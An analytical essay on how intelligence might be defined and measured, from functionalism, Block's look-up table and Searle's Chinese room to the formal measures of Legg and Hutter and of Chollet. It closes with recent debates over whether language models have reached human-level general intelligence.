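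Crane's treatment of IQ is also too hasty. Calling Spearman's common factor "intelligence" is a stipulation, but the correlations behind it were a discovery that nobody could have made by studying the meaning of a word. Crane could accept this as a fact about human capacities without helping anyone who wants to put a machine on the same scale, because the factor comes from differences between people.

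### A job that any material could do

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever it is made of. A drinks machine that charges two coins is a simple model. The first coin produces no drink but moves the machine into a second state, in which another coin produces a drink and moves it back to the first state. These rules fully define the second state, and an engineer could implement them with levers or a chip. According to Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam's early version of functionalism treated mental states in this way, as states in a far larger table of rules. Pain, for instance, might be the state that injury causes and that causes wincing and a wish for the pain to stop.

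In 1936, Turing showed that a single machine, given a description of any other computing machine, could compute whatever that machine computes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher and vice president at Google, builds on this result in *Life Intelligence Consciousness* (2025). He points out that the same computation can run on silicon chips, on cogs and gears, or with pencil and paper, and that functions in living things can also be carried out in different ways. Human cells make ATP, a molecule that carries energy, by one chemical route when they have oxygen and by another when they run short, and the body can use it either way. He argues that if intelligence is a function in this sense, then a successful imitation of intelligence is intelligence.

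Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence as the ability to "model, predict, and influence one's future", according to *The nature of intelligence and selves* (Bownds, 2026), a summary of his book that Anthropic's Claude wrote at Bownds's request. His definition also includes the idea that intelligences can evolve together into a larger one. On this account, a bacterium that anticipates where food will be already has a little intelligence. Other creatures are harder to predict than food because they make predictions too. What I do depends on what I expect you to do, and you are trying to work out what I expect. Agüera y Arcas thinks that brains grew large in several groups of animals, including whales, birds and primates, mainly to cope with this problem as social groups grew. In his view, a creature that models others who are modelling it also comes to model itself. He applies the same reasoning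 to language models, which learn from text that describes many people and have to keep track of what a user knows and wants.

In the book he proposed that prediction "may be the whole story", a phrase quoted in Open Forum's *Is AI intelligent?*. In December 2026 he said that he had overstressed prediction. The correction fits his own definition, which includes influencing the future as well as predicting it. A tide table, for example, contains excellent predictions but cannot act on them. According to Bownds's summary, the book already describes choosing as imagining several futures and discarding the worse ones, much as AlphaGo pruned its search. Prediction could not have been the whole story, because choosing this way also requires preferences.

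John Searle, an American philosopher and a leading critic of functionalism, objected that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave them wet, so nobody should expect a simulation of thinking to think. The comparison works only if simulating thinking, like simulating a storm, does not produce the real thing. But a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them, and a simulated chess move can win a real game. The storm example does not settle whether intelligence is more like a storm or more like addition, which is what functionalists and their critics disagree about.

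The breadth of the account is a more serious problem. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) describes an experiment that Agüera y Arcas has shown audiences to support his view that life is a kind of computation. It began with random bytes and a programming language of eight basic instructions. After a few million interactions, programs that copied themselves appeared and then grew more complex. The experiment is good evidence that something like reproduction can arise without a designer, but it is much weaker evidence about intelligence unless one already counts every self-maintaining process as slightly intelligent. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of the book, Agüera y Arcas writes that one could make a principled case for dating AGI to the 1940s, when machines first learned to predict sequences, although the machine he mentions did little more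 than follow a flashlight down a corridor. He means this as a reason to stop arguing about thresholds, but it also shows how little his definition excludes.

The argument from Turing also has a gap. When one computer runs a description of another, it goes through the other's steps. But in mathematics, two procedures compute the same function whenever they give the same outputs for the same inputs, even if their steps differ. A functionalist therefore has to say whether intelligence depends on the steps or only on matching outputs to inputs. If matching outputs are enough, some very stupid machines count as intelligent.

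### Block's look-up table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the American philosopher Ned Block, argues against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block says "capacity" so that the definition covers an intelligent person who is paralysed or playing dumb. He then imagines a machine built from a list of every conversation that two people could type in an hour. A large team of programmers keeps only the conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that start with all three lines and repeats the process.

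The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers would already have thought of it. Block concludes that intelligence can't be the capacity for sensible conversation, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The obvious objection is that the list would be too large to build. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has about a hundred sentences, the number of possible conversations is 10¹⁵ to the hundredth power, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

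In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculates how long such a machine could keep up a conversation. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information. That is about 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. He generously allows the machine to store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across and far smaller than any particle. A store as big as his estimate of the universe would hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits and run out after 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older and correspondingly larger, the machine would gain about half a second. Answers also can't cross the store faster than light, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. With a more realistic density of a terabit per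 cubic centimetre, a store one mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

Block had anticipated the objection about size and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute such a claim. A definition of life that included paper clips would be wrong even if nobody ever made one. I think Block is right about the definition, but I also think Shieber is right about the test, because Turing offered success at his game as evidence, and evidence doesn't have to exclude machines too big for the universe. On Shieber's figures, five minutes of talk allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ conversations, so anything that passes a test of that length is doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

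The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with a trillion adjustable values, stored at 16 bits each, would have room for a table covering less than three seconds of conversation. The models that kept up five-minute conversations in Jones and Bergen's experiment must therefore have worked out most of their replies by some method other than looking them up. Shieber's calculation doesn't show how good that method is. It doesn't exclude, for example, the hybrid machine Block suggested, which combined a smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's.

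Another objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning by looking inside the machine. Block answers with the case of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves on the other's board, so the two are really playing each other. Anyone who found this out would stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence without feeling that the word had changed its meaning, so the ordinary concept already takes some account of method.

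Block's view doesn't require machines to work as people do, either. He imagines Martians who behave like humans but whose minds work on different principles, and says that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. He excludes only the kind of process the look-up machine uses. He admits that he can't say much about what that machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing that may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the more definite suggestion that the task of intelligence is to keep the number of possibilities to search from exploding. Block replies that anyone who adds this to the definition has accepted his main point, because it is a condition on how the machine works.

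A functionalist can accept that point too. The look-up machine matches a person's replies but has nothing inside that plays the role of a belief or a plan, so it fails a functionalist test of inner states. The disagreement returns with another of Block's machines, which calculates the path of every particle in someone's body to predict what that person would type. Block thinks this machine is not intelligent either, but this verdict is much less secure, because the simulation would reproduce everything that happens in the person's brain, including whatever makes the person intelligent.

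Searle's best-known argument, published in 1980, applies to every program. He imagined himself in a room, following an English rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in Chinese questions and receive excellent answers, but Searle understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer, too, only follows rules for manipulating symbols, so he concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

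The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics respond that a person running a second mind's program in his head needn't understand what that mind understands. Others propose connecting the program to cameras and limbs to give its symbols some link to things in the world, but Searle regarded the camera signals as just more symbols.

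The thought experiment is also convincing partly because it imagines the process on a modest scale. Running a model with a trillion values takes roughly two trillion arithmetical steps for each token, so a person doing one step a second would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single piece of a word. This is a reason to distrust anyone's confident sense of what such a room would be like, though it doesn't prove that the room understands. Because the argument is about understanding, someone could accept it and still call the room's answers intelligent in Crane's sense.

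### Choosing what to aim at

On all these views, something could be intelligent in pursuit of any goal. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" (quoted by Matuschak in *Rich Sutton*). The computer scientist Rich Sutton asked what would count as having a goal on this definition, and whether a thermostat has one. He answered that something has a goal when an observer finds it useful to think of it as having one. Neither the definition nor Sutton's answer depends on whether the goal is good.

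The philosopher Sasha Mudd objects to this omission in an essay of October 2026. According to Downes (2026), in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, she presents the issue as a dispute between the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason is the slave of the passions, meaning that people can use it to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want. Kant held that people can also use reason to judge their wants and goals, and that they are free because they can act on that judgement. Mudd thinks that those who treat intelligence as optimisation, the search for the best means to a given end, have sided with Hume. She fears that people who live with optimising machines will get used to being served and lose confidence in "asking what ends deserve our allegiance in the first place".

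Downes disagrees with her conclusion and says she should have discussed Hume's moral sense. For Hume, people approve and disapprove of actions through feeling, including feeling for others. Someone who wants revenge may also feel ashamed of wanting it, and the shame can outweigh the desire. A follower of Hume can therefore explain how people criticise their own goals without claiming that reason sets those goals. Kant's followers would answer that this describes how one feeling outweighs another but doesn't address whether it should.

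Ordinary usage only partly supports Mudd's view. People readily call a swindler intelligent, and tend to reserve "wise" for those who also choose their aims well. Another essay inspired by Kant, in Aeon, separates intelligence from personhood and identifies freedom as what sets humans apart. One can hold that position and share much of Mudd's view of human beings without including the choice of ends in the definition of intelligence. In an earlier column, Mudd warned that a society devoted to shortcuts to knowledge would weaken its capacity to learn. Researchers could test that prediction about people's behavior however "intelligence" is defined.

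### Facts and words

Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is about a word by forbidding the word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Block and his opponents agree about everything the look-up machine does and how it does it, so they disagree only about how to describe it. Whether a particular language model works more like that machine or more like a person is a question of fact, and people could still disagree about it without using the word "intelligent". The table applies this test to each of the four views and gives the consequence for the human yardstick.

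| What intelligence is | The human yardstick | A question of fact | A question about the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judgement of how well something is done | People can compare themselves with machines at a given task, but "human-level" has no single meaning overall | Whether machines outdo people at every task or only at some | Which tasks count, and how much |
| A function that any material could carry out | Humans are one example among many | Whether a machine models and influences its surroundings as the definition requires | Whether to call bacteria slightly intelligent |
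| Behaviour produced in a suitable way | Matching human conversation is evidence, but not what intelligence consists in | What goes on inside the machine | Which inner processes are rich enough |
| The choice of ends as well as means | Humans set the standard by reasoning about what to want, and scores on set tasks miss this | Whether a machine can revise its aims for reasons | Whether to call this intelligence or wisdom |

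A question about what a word means can still have better and worse answers. The philosopher Barbara Gail Montero argues that AI is a form of intelligence just as digital photography is a form of photography. She denies that this is a verbal trick, because discoveries shape concepts. Her example is the atom, whose name comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". When physicists found that atoms have parts, they kept the word but changed the concept.

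The comparison is only partly useful to her. Physicists could revise their idea of the atom because they largely agreed about which things were atoms, but people disagree about whether bacteria, chess computers and language models are intelligent. Almost everyone accepts that humans are intelligent, so even those who reject humans as the standard usually begin with the human case.

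## Formal definitions of intelligence, with and without people in them

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. They started from definitions that experts had written with people in mind and summarized what these shared as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into an equation that applies equally to a person, a fly or a program. They wanted an absolute score because IQ only compares someone with a group, and the group of existing machines keeps changing.

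### A score over every possible environment

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment responds to each of an agent's actions with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one simple environment, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. A better agent also keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. Like animal trainers, Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions because many agents can't understand an explanation of the goal.

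An agent's universal intelligence is the sum, over all environments, of

2⁻ᴷ × V

The sum includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which cannot exceed 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas the results of a trillion coin tosses almost never have a description much shorter than the list itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

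There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already reward this preference for simplicity. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

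The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and the machine can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would do, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. They would call even Block's look-up machine intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, because they don't care how an agent works inside. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

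### Why the ranking depends on a language

Suppose there are only two environments, X with complexity 3 and Y with complexity 5. X has a weight of 1/8 (0.125) and Y has a weight of 1/32 (about 0.031). Agent A earns 0.9 in X and 0.2 in Y, so its score is 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.031, or about 0.119. Agent B earns 0.5 in X and 1.0 in Y, so its score is about 0.094. A scores higher, although B earns more total reward, because X counts four times as much as Y. If the complexities were swapped, B would score much higher than A.

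| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X is simpler | Score if Y is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

The complexities could change places because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for shuffling cards, card games have short programs. Computer scientists call the chosen language, or the idealised computer that runs it, the reference machine. Switching reference machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This is negligible for many purposes, but in Legg and Hutter's formula a difference of two bits changes a weight by a factor of four, and twenty bits changes it by a factor of about a million. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends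 almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex.

Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones if the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be when the choice of machine is unrestricted. They take any rule of behaviour a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and construct a reference machine that gives enormous weight to an environment where any departure from the rule brings zero reward for ever. When the rule is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high on this machine as any agent can. An AIXI built on such a machine also obeys the rule, to avoid the zero reward, and if the rule is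 a bad one it scores close to the minimum on the original measure. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

They agree that such a machine is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried weighting each machine by how easily the others could imitate it, and found that no stable set of weights exists. One could require a short translation to and from some ordinary machine, but the choice of ordinary machine would still be arbitrary. The requirement could also let in distorted machines. Such a machine may need only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, and still make AIXI follow a given rule whenever the rule's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum.

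Comparing agents task by task, as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does, avoids the choice of weights only if one agent does better on every task. No agent does better than another in every computable environment, because Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent there is an environment that rewards what it does and punishes a rival for doing otherwise. Most of these environments are contrived, and a sensible person would ignore them, but that judgment already depends on the world we live in.

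### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems appear to be an even stronger objection to the idea of general intelligence. In one version, due to David Wolpert, every learning method averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible problems with yes-or-no answers.

For example, suppose someone has studied many mushrooms, each labelled edible or poisonous, and must now classify two more. Both could be edible, both could be poisonous, or there could be one of each, in either order. If these four outcomes are equally likely whatever the earlier mushrooms were like, then any pair of guesses gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the last. That is four correct answers out of eight, which is no better than guessing without having studied any mushrooms.

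The theorem holds because it weights all possible problems equally. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out, this assumption implies that the examples a learner has seen are no evidence about those it hasn't seen. If the assumption were true, nobody could learn from experience. Legg and Hutter had already replied to a critic that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally.

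There is also evidence that real problems are far from a random selection. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) notes that real datasets usually compress well, while hardly any random data can be compressed. At most about one random string in 500 has a description ten bits shorter than itself. The researchers also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, arranged the numbers like pixels in a picture, and gave them to neural networks designed for images. The networks still learned to make useful predictions. This suggests that very different problems share enough structure for one learner to do well on many of them. The researchers observe that general designs such as the transformer have replaced many specialised ones.

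A stronger theorem, in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), doesn't assume that all problems are equally likely. It shows that every learner fails at some task where another learner succeeds. No learner can therefore master everything learnable, but the theorem doesn't rule out one that can master everything people are ever likely to give it, since its failures may all be on tasks that nobody encounters.

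### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, took a different lesson from these theorems. A learner has to make assumptions about its world, so a fair measure of intelligence has to allow for the knowledge it started with. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objects to measuring skill alone because developers can "buy" it by programming in what they know or by supplying unlimited training data. For a video game, they could in principle store a vast table of situations with a good move for each. Like Deep Blue's critics, he treats skill at chess as evidence of intelligence in people but not in programs, whose skill he attributes to the intelligence of the programmers.

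He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a chosen range of tasks. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and skill is how well the system ends up doing it. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, relative to the solution's length. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly.

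Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both points, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A learner that kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled −0.1 correctly. Legg and Hutter's definition rewards a preference for simplicity, whereas Chollet warns that the simplest summary of past data can discard information the learner will need later.

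Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so it scores (0.8 × 1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The second needs experience of 0.7, so it scores (0.8 × 1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.7), or 0.5. They are equally skilled, but the first is twice as intelligent on this task. A program that contained the whole solution from the start would score zero, since it would have nothing left to generalise.

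Legg and Hutter deny that efficiency belongs in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But this example is about brain size, while Chollet's formula is about information, and Legg and Hutter's own measure also favours agents that learn quickly from data. The two definitions conflict more directly over the knowledge a system starts with, which Chollet subtracts and Legg and Hutter count in full.

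Chen and colleagues, in their *Nature* article arguing that current AI has general intelligence, also reject efficiency as a test. In a passage quoted in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who takes one. Chollet could agree and still say that the faster learner is more intelligent. Ordinary usage partly supports him, since people call fast learners clever, but they also call an experienced judge intelligent without asking how long the training took. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) reasonably holds that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to efficiency in acquiring skills, but that it is hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

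### Why Chollet puts people in

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale. "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary," he writes. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a set of athletic tests would reveal a general factor much like Spearman's. That factor wouldn't imply that a fit person can cope with any physical environment, since human bodies would fail on Venus and almost everywhere else in the universe.

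Chollet thinks the mind is similar. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, using the perceptual skills they also use to navigate. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Human intelligence is therefore general "only in a limited sense", although it reaches far beyond the tasks that shaped its evolution. Any measure of intelligence needs a range of tasks, and Chollet argues that the tasks relevant to humans are the only range researchers can currently assess meaningfully.

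Chollet includes human prior knowledge to make the test fair. A machine would be at a disadvantage on human tasks if it lacked the basic assumptions that infants have, and at an advantage if it had extra knowledge of the task. Test designers should therefore state what knowledge a test assumes. Chollet uses Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that lists four kinds of innate assumption: that the world contains lasting, solid objects; that some of them are agents with goals; that small numbers of things can be compared and added; and that things have distances and directions from one another and can be inside one another. His puzzle test, ARC, assumes this knowledge but no language or schooling. Other animals share much of it, so the assumptions are less specific to humans than the word "anthropocentric" suggests.

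Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly and its results depend on a reference machine. Chollet also acknowledges that the value of each task is subjective. He offers the definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Whether human intelligence is general became a public dispute in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder, he argued that the term refers to human-level intelligence, and that people are highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." In a Paris talk earlier that year, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had called AGI "kind of a misnomer" for the same reason.

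Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are "extremely general" because, like Turing's universal machine, they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

LeCun and three colleagues answered the following February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is equivalent to a universal machine. Even if it is, they argue, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they can't perceive what they are missing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess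 only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him.

Hassabis's argument proves too little because, given unlimited memory, almost any computer is universal in Turing's sense, so universality can't be what makes a brain more intelligent than a cheap laptop. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes the related point that a universal machine can imitate any other machine but may do so far more slowly. If acting intelligently includes acting quickly enough, the imitation could be much less intelligent.

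LeCun's side is right about the size of the space of possible problems, but that matters less than the paper suggests. Calling someone a general practitioner doesn't imply that they can treat every conceivable disease, and Hassabis had explicitly distinguished general from universal. The comparison with Carlsen also still uses a relative standard, since it ranks him against today's computers instead of against other people.

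Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no free lunch theorem against Legg and Hutter, arguing that no finite system can be strong in all computable environments. This is a poor objection because Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, not a goal that researchers had to reach, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. Goldblum and colleagues' finding that unrelated datasets share structure weakens the further claim that AI must specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, but add that it can also do harm.

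In place of AGI they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do and can learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They criticise other definitions for depending on people, yet theirs uses human performance as the threshold and utility to decide which other tasks count. They don't define "utility", but suggest it could mean economic value or the agreement of society, both of which depend on what people want.

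### Whether a definition can do without people

Legg and Hutter's equation mentions no species, but nobody can calculate it. It could still be useful. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which no finite set of tests can fully check, though statisticians still test for many kinds of pattern. Similarly, a tester could try an agent in a large sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and described the task as "not straightforward". The tester has to choose a programming language in which to write the environments, so Leike and Hutter's objection also applies in practice.

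A usable test of this kind already existed for a narrower ability. The C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the 1990s, asks for the next letter in sequences of known complexity. Its measure of complexity counts the running time as well as the length of a program that produces the sequence, which makes the complexity possible to calculate. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between one series that goes forwards two letters at a time and another that goes backwards. Legg and Hutter report that people have taken the test with reasonable results. Unlike in an IQ test, the difficulty of a question doesn't depend on how many people get it right. But anyone taking the test has to know the order of the alphabet, and Hernández-Orallo had to decide that predicting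 letters was worth testing.

A usable definition therefore doesn't need human performance as its standard, but it does need a choice of tasks and of how much each one counts. Someone could make that choice without considering people, for instance by picking a reference machine at random, but then the most intelligent agent might be one that does nothing, and nobody would have a reason to care about the ranking.

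Choosing tasks because they matter to people doesn't make people the unit of measurement. A weather service puts most of its thermometers where people live, but a reading of 20 degrees doesn't depend on how well anyone tolerates heat. In Chollet's formula, human interests determine which tasks count, and human innate knowledge determines what a fair test may assume, but a machine can still score higher than any person.

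## Tests that measure machines against people

Most people who compare machines with humans use a looser definition than Chollet's. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the informal idea that a system has general intelligence if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and concludes that the best language models already have it. *Nature* published the article as a comment in February, and philosophers and scientists have argued about it since.

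The four researchers work in philosophy, data science and linguistics at UC San Diego. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, reports that they look for both breadth and depth, which means strong performance in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first, which they call Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers.

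Chen and colleagues use inference to the best explanation, which concludes that whatever would best explain an observation is probably true. When a student solves algebra problems and explains her solutions, people conclude without looking inside her head that she understands algebra, because nothing else explains her performance as well. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same rule to machines, and they point out that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than already exists for the models.

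### Whether it matters how the answer was produced

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, accepts this form of argument but thinks it must use everything we know. In comments on Daily Nous, he compares the problem to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell a shopper that an apple grew on a tree, but not once the shopper learns that many people have spent a long time making imitation fruit and that the shop may stock it. Likewise, Maudlin thinks it matters that one answer came from a human brain without the help of a phone and another from a machine that engineers built, so it is not bias to draw different conclusions from the same words.

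Maudlin is right that all the available information counts. Developers train language models on human writing, so a good imitation would be expected to converse like a human, and such conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. This point has less force against the second tier, because the solution to a new olympiad problem has to be right, not just look right. Maudlin goes further and takes Block's look-up table to show that no performance could ever be enough. The table would have to be bigger than the visible universe, and he adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being that big. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question. The available information also includes what researchers find inside the models, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner replies in the same discussion that some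 of these findings justify crediting the models with something like algorithms.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, gives a more specific reason to look beyond the answers. It describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models tended to give a confident one. A test that scored only the verdicts would have missed this difference. Confidence is also behaviour, though, and a better test could score it, so the experiment is stronger evidence against crude tests than against judging by behaviour.

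Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence rejects the comparison itself. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people built the concept of intelligence from the human case, and that we attribute intelligence to one another because we have no other explanation of what people do. He says we can explain what language models do by the statistical prediction of the next token. In a longer Italian version, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he accepts that nobody can easily retrace the steps behind a given output, but says this makes the models complex, not mysterious. To establish that a machine is intelligent, in his view, one would have to show that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

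No physical system could meet this condition. If neuroscientists explained everything people do by the activity of nerve cells, we would no longer have a reason under Vannacci's rule to call people intelligent, though nothing about people would have changed. Knowing that developers train a model to predict tokens also does not explain how the model performs so well. Leon Bergen, one of the four, says of the models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

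Two explanations at different levels can both be true. Electric currents account for every move a chess computer makes, but it is still useful to know that the computer is threatening the queen. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether this higher-level kind of description works for language models by checking whether a model's different outputs can be predicted from one underlying set of beliefs. The description worked poorly for early models and well for highly capable ones. The paper leaves open whether these are beliefs in the full sense, but its result counters Vannacci's suggestion that the mechanism leaves nothing for such descriptions to explain.

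The philosopher Edward Feser defends an older argument by James Ross that a machine's behaviour can't show that it thinks. A function could match addition for every pair of numbers anyone has ever added but give 5 for all larger ones. Everything a calculator has done fits this function as well as it fits addition, so nothing physical about the calculator determines which one it computes. Feser holds that a person who adds is definitely adding, and concludes that human thought can't be wholly physical and that machines don't think. But a person's brain has also handled only finitely many sums. The argument therefore depends on the premise that human thoughts have a definite content that no physical fact determines, and someone who believes that brains do the thinking will reject that premise. Even if Feser is right, his argument is about what a machine's answers mean and doesn't limit how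 many tasks the machine can do.

### Bodies, goals and slow learning

Chen and colleagues say that critics who think intelligence requires a body show anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him any less intelligent. Daniel Story finds this puzzling because Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans perform, the alien may be intelligent but lacks general intelligence by that definition.

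They could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, or that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task, but then the verdict depends on which tasks they choose to count. A better answer is to treat humans as an example of general intelligence rather than its definition. They seem to intend this, because in a passage quoted in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* they say they would rather work out what the concept covers from many cases, including Einstein, aliens and oracles, than stipulate a definition. This answers Story's objection, but establishing that the models are at human level still requires measuring them against people.

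Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks the examples of the alien and Hawking miss the point. In his view, critics ask for a body because general intelligence may require adapting to feedback from one's surroundings, and Hawking received plenty of such feedback. This is a fair criticism of the examples, but current machines can meet the requirement too. A coding agent adapts to feedback when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

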